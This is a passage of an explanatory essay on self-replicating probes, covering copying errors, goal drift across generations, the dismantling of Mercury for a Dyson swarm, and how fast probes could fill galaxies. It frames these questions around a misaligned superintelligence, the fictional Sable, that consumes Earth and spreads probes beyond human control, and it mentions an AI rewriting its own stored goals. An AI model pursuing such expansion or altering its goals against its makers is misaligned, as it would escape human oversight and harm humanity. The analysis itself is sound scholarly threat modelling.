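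His group had made some of this by 2022. They had printed the parts of a working electric motor, though people did some of the assembly, and had laid molten aluminium directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and insulation together. An earlier printed motor, with printed gears, had moved two jointed panels in a simple demonstration of self-assembly. They had not yet printed a vacuum tube, and the printer meant to combine these processes was still under construction. In 2024 Ellery and colleagues reported extracting silica, alumina and aluminium from imitation lunar soil.

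Ellery's *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a later version of the plan, a 20-tonne factory module on a moon, powered by a simple nuclear reactor that produces about two megawatts. Ellery prefers moons to asteroids because an asteroid has almost no gravity to hold material in place, and the necessary ores lie on different asteroids in different orbits. His general rule is to use the crudest technology that will do the job, since every refinement adds something else the machine must be able to make.

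These results make the mechanical half of the problem look manageable, but they offer much less evidence about the electronics. An Nvidia H100, a chip used to train many AI systems, contains 80 billion transistors. Replacing each with a one-gram vacuum tube would take 80,000 tonnes of tubes, the mass of 4,000 of Ellery's factory modules. Analogue circuits would need fewer tubes, and vacuum tubes might be enough to steer a digging machine. But the probe also needs something to plan the work, and *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018) identifies the AI's main challenge as adapting the probe's design to whatever a star system contains. A superintelligence that ran on chips would have to bring them or learn to make them on site.

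Manufacturing in space is far less advanced than either design requires. A printer has made plastic parts on the International Space Station since 2016, and the European Space Agency's metal printer made its first part there in 2024. Both printers used material from Earth. The space probe Hayabusa2 brought back about 5 grams of material from one asteroid and OSIRIS-REx about 122 grams from another, whereas Freitas's factory would process nearly four tonnes of ore every second.

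Computing in orbit has advanced further, but only by launching chips made on the ground. Starcloud put an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. Google announced the same month that it aimed to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. Such projects may show how to power and cool large computers in space, which a Dyson swarm would also require, but they don't advance closure, the ability of a machine to make all its own parts.

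### Whether copying errors would stop the probes

A machine that can make all its own parts still has to make them accurately, generation after generation. The biologist Axel Kowald argued in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2015) that probes would fail at this, and that their failure could explain why we have found none in the Solar System. Slightly faulty machinery builds faultier machinery until nothing works, which biologists call an error catastrophe. More accurate machinery would prevent this, but accuracy takes resources. Kowald argued that because probes have limited resources and lifespans, the best design would always give up some accuracy and so eventually break down.

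Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make the copying as accurate as anyone likes. Freitas's probe shows how this might work. Its blueprint is about 9 × 10¹² bits long, a little over a terabyte, and the probe carries it in six stores. Three stay near the factory, and crawlers bury the other three on the far side of the moon. To read the blueprint, the computers compare two stores and, where the two differ, use the version that matches a third.

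Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance, p, of being wrong by the time the next probe is ready, and errors in different stores are independent. A single store would pass on about 9,000 errors. With three stores, a majority vote gets a bit wrong only if at least two stores have that bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3p². With five stores, at least three must have it wrong, and the probability is about 10p³.

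| Stores in the vote | Chance that a given bit comes out wrong | New errors per blueprint | New errors in 400 billion blueprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 9,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00003 | 11 million |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.04 |

With five stores, probes could reach every star in the galaxy, probably without a single wrong bit among them. More elaborate codes correct more errors for the space they take up. The Golay code, one of Ellery's examples, adds 11 check bits to every 12 bits of data and can repair any three errors among the 23. Storing the same 12 bits three times takes 36 bits and fails if two copies of the same bit are wrong.

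Ellery thinks copying has to stay accurate for only about 24 generations, because if the number of probes triples each time, 24 generations would produce one for every star. But to cross the galaxy in 24 hops, a line of probes would have to travel more than 4,000 light-years per hop. At ten light-years per hop, the crossing takes 10,000 generations. With three-store voting, the line would then have about a one in four chance of picking up a wrong bit during the crossing. With five stores, the risk would still be negligible.

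Kowald's point about resources matters little here, because data storage is now much lighter. Freitas allowed 54 tonnes for his six stores, using the magnetic disks and tapes of his day, and a memory card the size of a fingernail now holds about as much as one of those stores. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. If a faulty copying program writes the same mistake into every store, a vote among them will not detect it.

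His argument is stronger for the machinery, because a worn lathe can cut a bad screw even from a perfect drawing. Ellery relies on precise measurement and calibration to deal with this. A factory can check its tools against something it did not inherit from its parent, such as the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star, so wear in one generation need not carry over to the next. Some probes would still fail outright, but if each working probe launches n copies and a fraction q of them work, the population grows as long as nq is greater than 1. With Freitas's nine launches per factory, the number of probes would hold steady even if eight out of nine failed.

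### Whether distant copies would keep the first AI's goals

An AI's goals are data too, so the same vote that protects the drawing of a pump protects them from accidental damage. Changes caused by learning are harder to prevent, because an AI that runs a factory for 1,000 years in an unfamiliar place has to learn from what happens there, and its goals may change as a result. Ellery proposes keeping a probe's control software in a read-only form that prevents learning, so that it cannot depart from its instructions, but this is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the probe adapt to new surroundings.

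A compromise would be to let each AI learn but give its offspring the original version. Every generation would then start with the first AI's goals but without its parent's experience. This works only if the parent cooperates. A majority vote among the stored copies guards against damage from cosmic rays, but an AI whose goals had already changed would control all the stores and could rewrite them. Ellery also suggests improving distant probes by broadcasting new designs to them, but anyone able to forge such a message could then change the probes.

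Changed goals would matter most if they helped a probe to spread. Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) considers how interstellar colonists would behave after a long race outward, whatever they had wanted at the start. Those at the front are too far away for anyone to police, and whoever reaches the next empty stars first gets them. Over time the frontier fills with the descendants of colonists whose habits, such as how long they stopped and how many ships they launched, carried them outward fastest. They use up whatever resources help them stay ahead, which is the "burning" in the title.

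Small differences in how long probes stay at each star accumulate over many hops. Suppose one line of probes spends 1,000 years at each star, another spends 500, and each flight takes 50 years. After 100,000 years the slower line has made 95 hops and the faster one 182. If the faster line saved 500 years at each star by dropping some other goal, the probes at the frontier would lack that goal.

Selection acts on inherited differences, however, and accurate copying leaves very few. Freitas assumed a mutation rate like that of living genes, about one in a million, and concluded that significant evolution would take at least a million generations, or a billion years. He thought probes could explore the galaxy in about ten million years. His estimate for evolution falls to between one and ten million years if probes meet and combine their blueprints, as organisms do in sexual reproduction, and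 he thought predators and prey might then have time to appear. Ellery expects accurate copying to prevent this. He argues that even without accurate copying, the numbers of predators and prey would rise and fall in cycles, and the probes would not die out.

Hanson's colonists can differ from the start, without any copying errors. If several rival AIs launched probes at about the same time, the race he describes would begin immediately. The two published stories each end with a single AI in control. Its probes would all leave with the same goals and have no reason to race one another.

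Carl Shulman gave a different reply in a 2012 essay, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He argued that colonists who care about something besides spreading can behave like pure spreaders until the race is over, then use the resources of all the stars they took to pursue their other goals. Waiting barely slows them down. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could therefore fill the galaxy almost as fast as one that wanted only to fill the galaxy.

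This works for goals that can be postponed. A probe cannot postpone a rule against disturbing inhabited planets, because it has to follow the rule on arrival, when a detour would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Selection at the frontier would therefore act much more strongly against such a rule than against a goal such as proving theorems.

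## Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation of a launch to every reachable galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a plan for launching probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm to power the launch. The six hours of the title are the time the swarm would need to collect enough energy for the whole launch. The plan needs only two or three generations of probes, whereas probes that hop from star to star would go through thousands on their way across the galaxy. Each generation is another chance for faulty copying or a change of goals.

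Armstrong and Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to know why nobody from another galaxy has reached ours. They worked out what humans could do if we all badly wanted to colonise the universe, and used that to judge what aliens could have done. Little of the calculation depends on who launches the probes. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser asked Sandberg how hard colonisation would be for a civilisation on Earth with artificial general intelligence.

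### From an acorn to a 30-gram replicator

Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, the study of machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. They add two assumptions to separate the plausible from the merely possible. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, which includes making self-copying machines and artificial minds. The second is that machines will be able to do any task that people can, including building more machines. The size of a project then matters much less, because a workforce that multiplies can handle one as large as a planet. They concede that estimating when, how or whether anyone could build such machines is far harder than checking the designs against physics.

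Armstrong and Sandberg take plants as a model for the replicator. They describe an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for more acorns. Instructions would add almost no weight, since a gram of DNA can hold nearly 10²¹ bits, about a hundred million times the size of the blueprint for Freitas's probe. They imagine a replicator that crawls over an asteroid like a centipede, spreads its first solar collectors and draws materials out of the rock as roots do. They settle on a mass of 30 grams, including an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper bound is Freitas's 500-tonne replicator, which is 17 million times heavier.

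The acorn is weak evidence for the 30-gram figure. An acorn grows in soil, air and water and makes wood, whereas the replicator has to start in a vacuum and make computer chips, mirrors and launchers. Nothing in nature does that, so the assumption about copying nature does not quite apply. The 30 grams is best read as a guess, and the range up to 500 tonnes as a measure of its uncertainty.

### A million times the payload, just to stop

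The launcher stays at home, but each probe has to carry its own brakes. The relativistic rocket equation gives the fuel it needs:

Δv = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)]

Here Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, u is the speed of the exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the probe's mass before and after braking. The exhaust speed follows from u/c = √(2η − η²), where η is the share of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg put η at about 0.08 per cent for nuclear fission, 0.36 per cent for fusion and 17.6 per cent for antimatter, after allowing for the weight of the rocket. These values give exhaust speeds of 4, 8.4 and 57 per cent of light speed.

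To stop from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs an initial mass (m₀) roughly a million times its final mass (m₁), since ln(m₀/m₁) must be about 13.8. The 30-gram replicator therefore needs a probe of about 31 tonnes. Stopping it from 99 per cent of light speed with fission would take more mass than Jupiter has. The plan therefore uses fission for launches at 50 per cent of light speed, fusion for 80 per cent and antimatter for 99 per cent, with probe masses rounded up to 35 tonnes, 15 tonnes and 5 kilograms respectively.

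Because the mass grows exponentially, a small shortfall in engine performance increases it greatly. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the fission engine extracts 90 per cent of the theoretical energy, and they admit that this may be their least conservative choice. At 50 per cent, the mass would rise from 31 tonnes to about 3,400.

The engine also has to keep working as the probe shrinks to 30 grams. A chain reaction needs about 50 kilograms of bare uranium-235, and close to a kilogram even in the best arrangement, so the engine would stop before the probe got that small. If the smallest working engine and its payload weighed 30 kilograms, the whole design would have to be a thousand times heavier, at 35,000 tonnes per probe.

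Some fuels would also decay during the journey. The fusion figure is for deuterium and tritium, and tritium has a half-life of about 12 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, but a fission probe would need more than two billion years to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away, and over 85 per cent of its fuel would have decayed by then. A designer could choose longer-lasting fuels, such as deuterium with helium-3, but would need a different engine.

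The plan leaves out several ways of stopping that use little or no fuel. A probe might slow down by dragging a magnetic field through the target galaxy's thin gas, or by using the gravity of its stars. If one of these methods works, the rocket's problems matter much less.

### Taking Mercury apart in 31 years

The energy for the launch comes from a Dyson swarm, and the material for the swarm comes from Mercury. Machines mine the planet and make solar collectors, which power more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

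1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power.
2. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
3. A tenth of the power goes into lifting material off the planet. The rest goes into processing it, or is lost.
4. Turning material into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

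The growth can be reconstructed from the sunlight at Mercury, which delivers about 9,200 watts per square metre. At that intensity, the first panels provide about 3 billion watts, of which 300 million are used to lift material. Each kilogram needs about nine megajoules to escape Mercury, so the machines lift about 34 kilograms a second, or more than five million tonnes in five years. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, enough for about 680 square kilometres.

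Each five-year cycle multiplies the collecting area several hundred times. A full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun has an area of 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, and the swarm would reach that size in about six cycles, or 30 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's model takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet dismantled in the last four years. Changing the inputs makes little difference to the timescale. If only a hundredth of the power went into lifting material, the area would still grow about seventyfold per cycle, and the swarm would be complete in about 45 years.

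*Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* describes a more modest project, in which 5.5 billion satellites are built on Mars and launched into orbit around it. Within fifty years of construction starting, they would supply about 18 trillion watts, as much as humanity used in 2019. The Mercury swarm would supply about seven trillion times more. *Importance of being sufficiently realistic*, a sceptical reply to the astronomer Milan Ćirković, objects to the "hyper-stupendous cost" of such a structure. Cost is a poor objection to a plan in which machinery starts with one square kilometre of panels and makes the rest itself. But the plan assumes full automation, which leaves open whether the machinery can make the rest, the problem of closure again.

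Heat is a more serious objection. The pseudonymous blogger thequantummilkman points out in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* that by the end the swarm would be sending a large share of the Sun's output to Mercury. If all of the Sun's output turned to heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach 97,000 K to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material mentioned in the post melts at around 4,000 K.

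At 2,000 K, Mercury can radiate about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts. If the machines released one joule of heat for every joule of lifting, as thequantummilkman assumes, removing the planet at that temperature would take about 840 years. Armstrong and Sandberg's third assumption allows for up to nine joules of heat per joule of lifting, and if the surface had to radiate all of it, the work would take about 7,600 years.

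Thinner collectors would avoid most of this. The figure of 3.9 kilograms per square metre comes from spreading half of Mercury's mass over the sphere, which is equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury, or a seventh as much as the asteroid belt. Even if only half of the rock were usable, lifting enough for the film would take about 25 years at 2,000 K with nine joules of heat per joule of work. The struts would add to that time, but the machines could also mine asteroids, which can shed more heat per kilogram than a planet can.

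### What it would take to do the same to the Earth

A planet's binding energy is the energy needed to pull all its matter apart against its own gravity. The Earth's is about 2.5 × 10³² joules, nearly 140 times Mercury's. The Sun emits enough energy to match the Earth's figure in about a week. A swarm that delivered a third of the Sun's output as power, with a tenth of that power used to lift matter off the planet, would need thirty times as long, or between seven and eight months.

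That calculation covers the energy needed, but not how quickly machines could safely use it. Machines that used so much energy so quickly would heat the Earth's surface to around 45,000 K, nearly eight times as hot as the Sun's. If they kept the surface at 2,000 K, the work would take about 160,000 years at the same low efficiency. Only very efficient machines could work quickly within that limit. If 99 per cent of their power went into lifting, they could remove the Earth in a little under two centuries.

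An AI that only wanted to launch probes would not need to do any of this. The fusion fleet, the heaviest of those with 30-gram replicators, weighs about 23 billion tonnes, as much as a cube of rock two kilometres on each side, or four trillionths of the Earth's mass. If an AI consumed the whole planet, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, it would want the material for something else, such as computers.

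### How far a coasting probe gets

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes accelerate once and then coast, losing momentum in proportion to the expansion of space. When distances between galaxies have doubled, a probe that left at 50 per cent of light speed has slowed to 28 per cent, while one that left at 99 per cent has slowed only to 96 per cent. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) applies the same rule to stars and black holes, and finds that anything coasting out of our galaxy needs more than 1 per cent of light speed to get past the Virgo cluster, about 50 million light-years away.

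At the three launch speeds, the probes can reach galaxies that are now up to 4.0, 7.6 and 13.3 billion light-years away. Armstrong and Sandberg multiply the volumes within those distances by the density of bright galaxies and get about 116 million, 762 million and 4.1 billion destinations. Ord counts some 20 billion galaxies within the reach of light. His count is higher partly because light gets further than the probes and partly because his density includes fainter galaxies.

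A slow probe that stopped at galaxies along the way to build new launchers could keep its speed at half that of light, cover 8.25 billion light-years, and reach more than eight times as many galaxies as one that coasted all the way. Stopping would require more generations of copying, though Ord expects the stops to be short compared with the flights between them.

Even a direct launch gives the first AI little control over what happens at the destination. Ord calculates that nothing sent from here can travel more than 8.2 billion light-years and still send a message back. More than three-quarters of the galaxies on the 99-per-cent list lie beyond that distance, so the AI could never find out whether the copies it sent there had kept its goals.

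### Forty probes for each galaxy

At these speeds a speck of dust can destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade, and repair the damage. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain with a mass of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy. They estimate that intergalactic space contains 2.8 × 10⁻²⁸ grains of at least that size per cubic centimetre.

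If A is the area of the probe's front, d the distance and ρ the density of dangerous grains, then the probe meets dAρ of them on average. Its chance of meeting none is e^(−dAρ), so the number of probes to launch for each expected arrival is

R = e^(dAρ).

For the longest voyages, d is 1.3 × 10²⁸ centimetres. A probe with a front of one square centimetre would meet 3.5 dangerous grains on average, and R is about 34. Armstrong and Sandberg get a slightly lower number and round it up to 40. For the two slower speeds, R is below 2, and they allow two probes for each galaxy.

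The formula gives the most distant galaxies about a 30 per cent chance of receiving none of their 40 probes. But it assumes that the dust stays at today's density for the whole voyage, when the expansion of space will thin it out. Allowing for this cuts the average number of dangerous grains to about a third, so three or four launches per expected arrival would be enough.

The frontal area of one square centimetre is harder to defend. At the density of water, a five-kilogram probe that narrow would be 50 metres long, and the 35-tonne fission probe would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. A probe with a more practical frontal area of one square metre would hit hundreds of dangerous grains on the longest routes, so it would need a shield or a much tougher body. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a light shield flying ahead to break up incoming grains, but do not rely on it.

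Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable assumptions in the design, and warn that with ten times as much coarse dust it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. By their own formula, however, a needle-shaped probe would still have an 88 per cent chance of reaching the Virgo cluster through that much dust. Reaching galaxies billions of light-years away would take tens of thousands of launches per arrival, even after allowing for the thinning of the dust.

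The Milky Way contains far more dust than the space between galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg accept that a launch at full speed from our own Sun may be impossible. They propose building staging posts a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy (a parsec is 3.26 light-years) and launching from there. Probes could travel to the posts at a tenth of light speed, where they could survive grains 1,200 times heavier than at 99 per cent. A trip of 10,000 light-years would then take 100,000 years. Each post would need its own star and enough rock for another swarm, so this adds a full round of replication before the main launch.

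### Where the six hours come from

The fusion fleet needs the most energy. A 15-tonne probe at 80 per cent of light speed has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1.667. This is 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules, more than the energy of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in an hour. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes, with a total kinetic energy of 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers are 50 per cent efficient, so the swarm has to supply 2.74 × 10³⁰ joules. It delivers a third of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so this takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

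| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Galaxies | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy, 30 g replicator | Same, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
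| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes in the last row have no braking rocket and rely on the expansion of space to slow them down. A probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed would slow to 1 per cent of light speed only after distances between galaxies had grown about 700-fold, more than 100 billion years from now. The antimatter row assumes that making the fuel takes no more energy than the fuel contains. If only a millionth of the energy used ended up in the fuel, collecting enough energy would take roughly two decades.

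The last column is the one before it multiplied by 17 million, the ratio of the two replicators' masses. The figures for replicators of intermediate mass scale the same way. A 20-tonne replicator, the mass of the factory module Ellery proposes, would need about 38 years of the swarm's power with fission and 460 with fusion.

Uranium limits the heavy fission probes more than energy does. Each would weigh more than 500 million tonnes, nearly all of it uranium. If uranium makes up one part in a hundred million of each rocky planet, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, the fleet would need over a thousand times the uranium in all four. An AI with 500-tonne replicators and fission engines could still send probes to many galaxies, but not to all 116 million.

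The slow launches would also need a durable swarm. Its collectors have to follow orbits tilted at a wide range of angles, and Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) reports on the astronomer Brian Lacki's work on how hard it is for such structures to last. This hardly matters over six hours, but over 11,400 years something would have to keep repairing and steering the collectors.

### Launchers longer than the Earth's orbit is wide

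The six-hour figure refers to the energy needed for the launches, which could themselves take longer. Sending all 1.52 billion probes in six hours would require 70,000 launches a second. A single launcher firing once a second would take 48 years, and a thousand such launchers would take 18 days.

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest coilguns, which pull a projectile along a line of electromagnets, but say little about their size. For a constant acceleration a, as felt on board, a coilgun's length is (γ − 1)c²/a. Electronics in artillery shells can withstand around 10,000 times the Earth's gravity. At that acceleration, a coilgun for the fission probes would be nearly as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The fusion probes would need one four times that distance, and the antimatter probes one reaching from the Sun to well beyond Neptune. A tiny solid probe might tolerate a million times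 the Earth's gravity, but launching it at 99 per cent of light speed would still require a coilgun about as long as the distance from the Sun to Mercury.

Lasers or particle beams could push the probes without a barrel, but they would have to stay focused on a small target over the same distances, so the main difficulty would be aiming rather than construction. Neither approach conflicts with known physics, and an AI that had already built a Dyson swarm would have plenty of material. But a launcher of this size would be a project on the scale of the swarm, and the 31-year estimate doesn't include the time to build it.

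### Waking up after ten billion years

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a flight between galaxies differs from one between stars mainly in its length. They think a probe that can lie inert for thousands of years can probably do so for much longer. According to Ord, even at the speed of light, reaching half of the galaxies within range would take about 30 billion years. Time dilation shortens the journey for the fastest probes, whose clocks at first run seven times slower than ours, but the effect weakens as they slow down.

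No engineer has tested a machine over anything like this length of time. The repairs that the dust calculation relies on also need power. Drawing one watt for ten billion years would use 3 × 10¹⁷ joules, about 70 per cent of the energy from converting a five-kilogram probe's entire mass. The probe would therefore have to spend nearly the whole voyage switched off, with a timer or sensor that still worked at the end. Any antimatter on board would also have to be kept from touching its container throughout the voyage.

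Spare probes protect against random failures, such as a collision with a grain of dust, but not against a design flaw that makes every copy fail after a billion years. The AI could not test for such a flaw before the launch. Nearby galaxies are much safer targets because the trips are shorter. At half the speed of light, a probe could reach the Virgo cluster in about 100 million years and start building there long before other probes reached distant galaxies.

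### What waiting costs

Most of these problems would delay the launch, which matters only if the delay puts many galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year. At that rate, the 31 years spent on Mercury would lose around a hundred galaxies, and the 11,400 years of the slowest launch would lose about 34,000, or two millionths of the total. By his figures, a delay of a million years loses 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years 2 per cent, a billion years 20 per cent and ten billion years 80 per cent.

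A better engine increases the number of galaxies an AI can reach far more than an early launch does. An AI that waited a billion years to launch fusion probes would still reach about five times as many galaxies as one that launched fission probes now.

Sable's other reason to hurry was that stars are burning their fuel. Ord points out that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as energy. If an AI could use black holes for energy, the starlight lost while it waited would be a small part of the energy available.

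These estimates of the losses from delay are based on the assumption that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Results from DESI, a large survey of galaxy positions, suggest that it may be weakening, though Quanta Magazine's *Is Dark Energy Getting Weaker?* (2025) cautions that further data might not support this. Weakening dark energy could remove the event horizon, or even cause the universe to collapse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fitted one simple model of changing dark energy to the observations and found a 93.8 per cent probability, given his data and starting assumptions, that the expansion would eventually reverse. Galaxies would then stop moving out of reach, but a late start would leave an AI less time before the collapse.

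## How long self-replicating probes would take to fill the Milky Way

Scientists have argued about how long self-replicating probes would take to fill the Milky Way since 1980, when Frank Tipler considered a self-copying machine with human-level intelligence, carried by the rockets of his day. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) quotes his conclusion that it could explore or colonise the galaxy "in less than 300 million years". Tipler took the absence of such machines here as evidence that no other intelligent beings exist. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in 1983 that the spread would be more like slow diffusion, and that no prudent civilisation would start it.

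### Tipler's rocket

Tipler gave his assumptions in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982), an exchange of letters in *Physics Today*. His probe carries a payload of 1,000 tons and travels at 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light and less than twice the speed of Voyager 1. It brakes by rocket at the edge of the target system, moves around inside it using solar sails, and builds its copies from asteroids and comets. He estimated the cost at between 3 and 30 billion dollars, nearly all for fuel.

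At 30 kilometres a second, however, a probe needs a billion years to fly 100,000 light-years, even if it never stops. Crossing in 300 million years would take about 100 kilometres a second. Tipler's *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) gives an even shorter time, 100 million years, for a probe that reaches the nearest star in 40,000 years and so also travels at about 30 kilometres a second. The figure in his 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, less than a billion years, is easier to defend. Centauri Dreams (2026) reports a calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes at Voyager-like speeds could reach every star within 2 billion years. That is less than a sixth of the galaxy's age, so Tipler's argument holds even though his arithmetic is optimistic.

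### Front speed

With a faster rocket, most of the time goes on building copies instead of flying. If L is the length of a hop between stars, u the probe's speed and τ the replication time, each hop takes L/u + τ, and the edge of the colonised region advances at

front speed = L / (L/u + τ).

Space near the Sun contains about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year (Wiley, 2011, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*). A typical star there has about 17 others within ten light-years, so a probe can usually find one in roughly the right direction. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ten-light-year hop takes 100 years. If the probe then takes 500 years to replicate, each step takes 600 years, and the colonisation front advances at a sixtieth of the speed of light.

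| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Hop (light-years) | Replication time (years) | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 500 | 1 billion years |
| 1% | 10 | 500 | 15 million years |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1 million years |
| 10% | 10 | 500 | 6 million years |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 11 million years |
| 10% | 100 | 500 | 1.5 million years |
| 50% | 10 | 500 | 5.2 million years |

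In the six-million-year case, the probes spend one million years flying and five million copying themselves. Flying five times faster saves only 800,000 years, whereas making the hops ten times longer saves 4.5 million because the probes stop to copy themselves a tenth as often. The leading probes could therefore skip most stars, and later copies would quickly fill in behind them. A region 100 light-years in radius contains about 17,000 stars, and probes advancing from its centre at a sixtieth of light speed would reach its edge in 6,000 years.

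Wiley assumes that flights and stops each take a few decades, so the colonisation front advances at 5 per cent of light speed and crosses the galaxy in two million years. According to Gizmodo, Michael Hart reached the same total in 1975 for travel at a tenth of light speed with stops, and estimated 650,000 years without them.

### Whether probes would spread like a gas

The front-speed formula assumes that every hop leads outward. In 1981, Newman and Sagan compared interstellar colonisation to the diffusion of a gas, as Drake (1985) recounts. Gas molecules keep changing direction, so their typical distance from where they started grows only with the square root of time. A single probe that chose each ten-light-year hop at random would need about 100 million hops to get 100,000 light-years from home, which would take 60 billion years at 600 years a hop. A probe that always moved outward would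 need only 10,000 hops.

Copying greatly speeds up the spread of probes that hop in random directions. If every probe becomes two at each stop, there are soon so many lines of descent that a few travel nearly straight by chance, and those few determine how fast the front advances. For random hops in three dimensions, I calculate that the front moves at about 63 per cent of its straight-line speed, so the crossing takes 9.5 million years instead of six million.

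Sagan and Newman's settlers also multiply, but they spread slowly because their population grows slowly and they move on only when their home is crowded. Wiley distinguishes this from deliberate exploration, in which machines launch copies as soon as they can. Sagan and Tipler may also have disagreed less about speed than their debate suggests. In his 1986 letter, Tipler wrote that Sagan's calculations, like his own, showed the galaxy being filled in less than a billion years.

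### Whether caution would hold an AI back

Sagan and Newman also argued that a wise civilisation would never build such machines, because a faulty line of probes might destroy its makers' home or turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued more mildly, in the *Physics Today* letters, that a society able to plan a thousand years ahead would at least keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home.

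Tipler thought careful engineering could prevent runaway copying. He also pointed out that a species cannot control its distant biological descendants either, so fear of losing control is not a reason to avoid machines in particular.

Both sides assumed the builders would mean well. Wiley lists three ways in which runaway probes could arise: a malevolent civilisation releases them on purpose, a reckless one builds them badly, or a wise one makes a mistake. He dismisses the malevolent case because nobody in the debate was considering it. Yet that case is the closest of the three to a misaligned superintelligence, which might launch the probes deliberately, though without malice. People could be prudent enough not to build such an AI, but once they had lost control of it, only the AI's own caution could restrain its use of probes.

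A misaligned AI might well be cautious about letting its probes copy themselves, since probes whose goals had changed could become its rivals. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts that a strategic AI would keep copying slow and open to inspection. The delay would depend on who did the inspecting. If every probe had to ask the first AI for permission to copy itself, it would wait 20 years for an answer at the first star and 200,000 years at the far side of the galaxy. Over 10,000 hops, these waits would add up to a billion years. If each probe asked only its parent, ten light-years back, the total would be 200,000 years, but a parent whose own goals had changed would be an unreliable inspector.

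A built-in limit on the number of generations would need no messages. The editorial *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022) describes Ellery's proposal for such a limit, modelled on the counter that limits how often living cells divide. With ten-light-year hops, a limit of 100 generations would keep the probes within 1,000 light-years of home. An AI that wanted to fill the whole galaxy would have to allow about 10,000 generations, so a probe that went wrong early on would have thousands left. Cancer cells get round their counters, and the editorial says that probes would need several layers of protection.

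### Sending a probe to every star

An AI that distrusted its own copies could avoid most of this by launching a probe directly to each star. Tipler wanted self-copying probes because the builders would pay for only the first few. *What the Comments Taught Me* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) points out that either method fills the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Direct launches are faster because the probes don't stop on the way. At a tenth of light speed, the last probe from our Solar System would arrive after about 770,000 years.

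The energy required looked prohibitive to the astronomer Frank Drake, who estimated in the letters pages of *Physics Today* that sending one heavy probe at a tenth of light speed would take 10²² joules, as much as the United States produced in a century. A Dyson swarm that delivered a third of the Sun's output would supply that much in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Based on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for engines and launchers, a probe carrying a 500-tonne replicator and a fusion rocket for braking would have a total mass of about 1,650 tonnes. The swarm could collect enough energy to launch 400 billion such probes in about 55 days, and their combined mass would be less than a thousandth of that of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Each replicator would still have to copy its machinery to build an industry at its destination, but it would never have to launch another probe.

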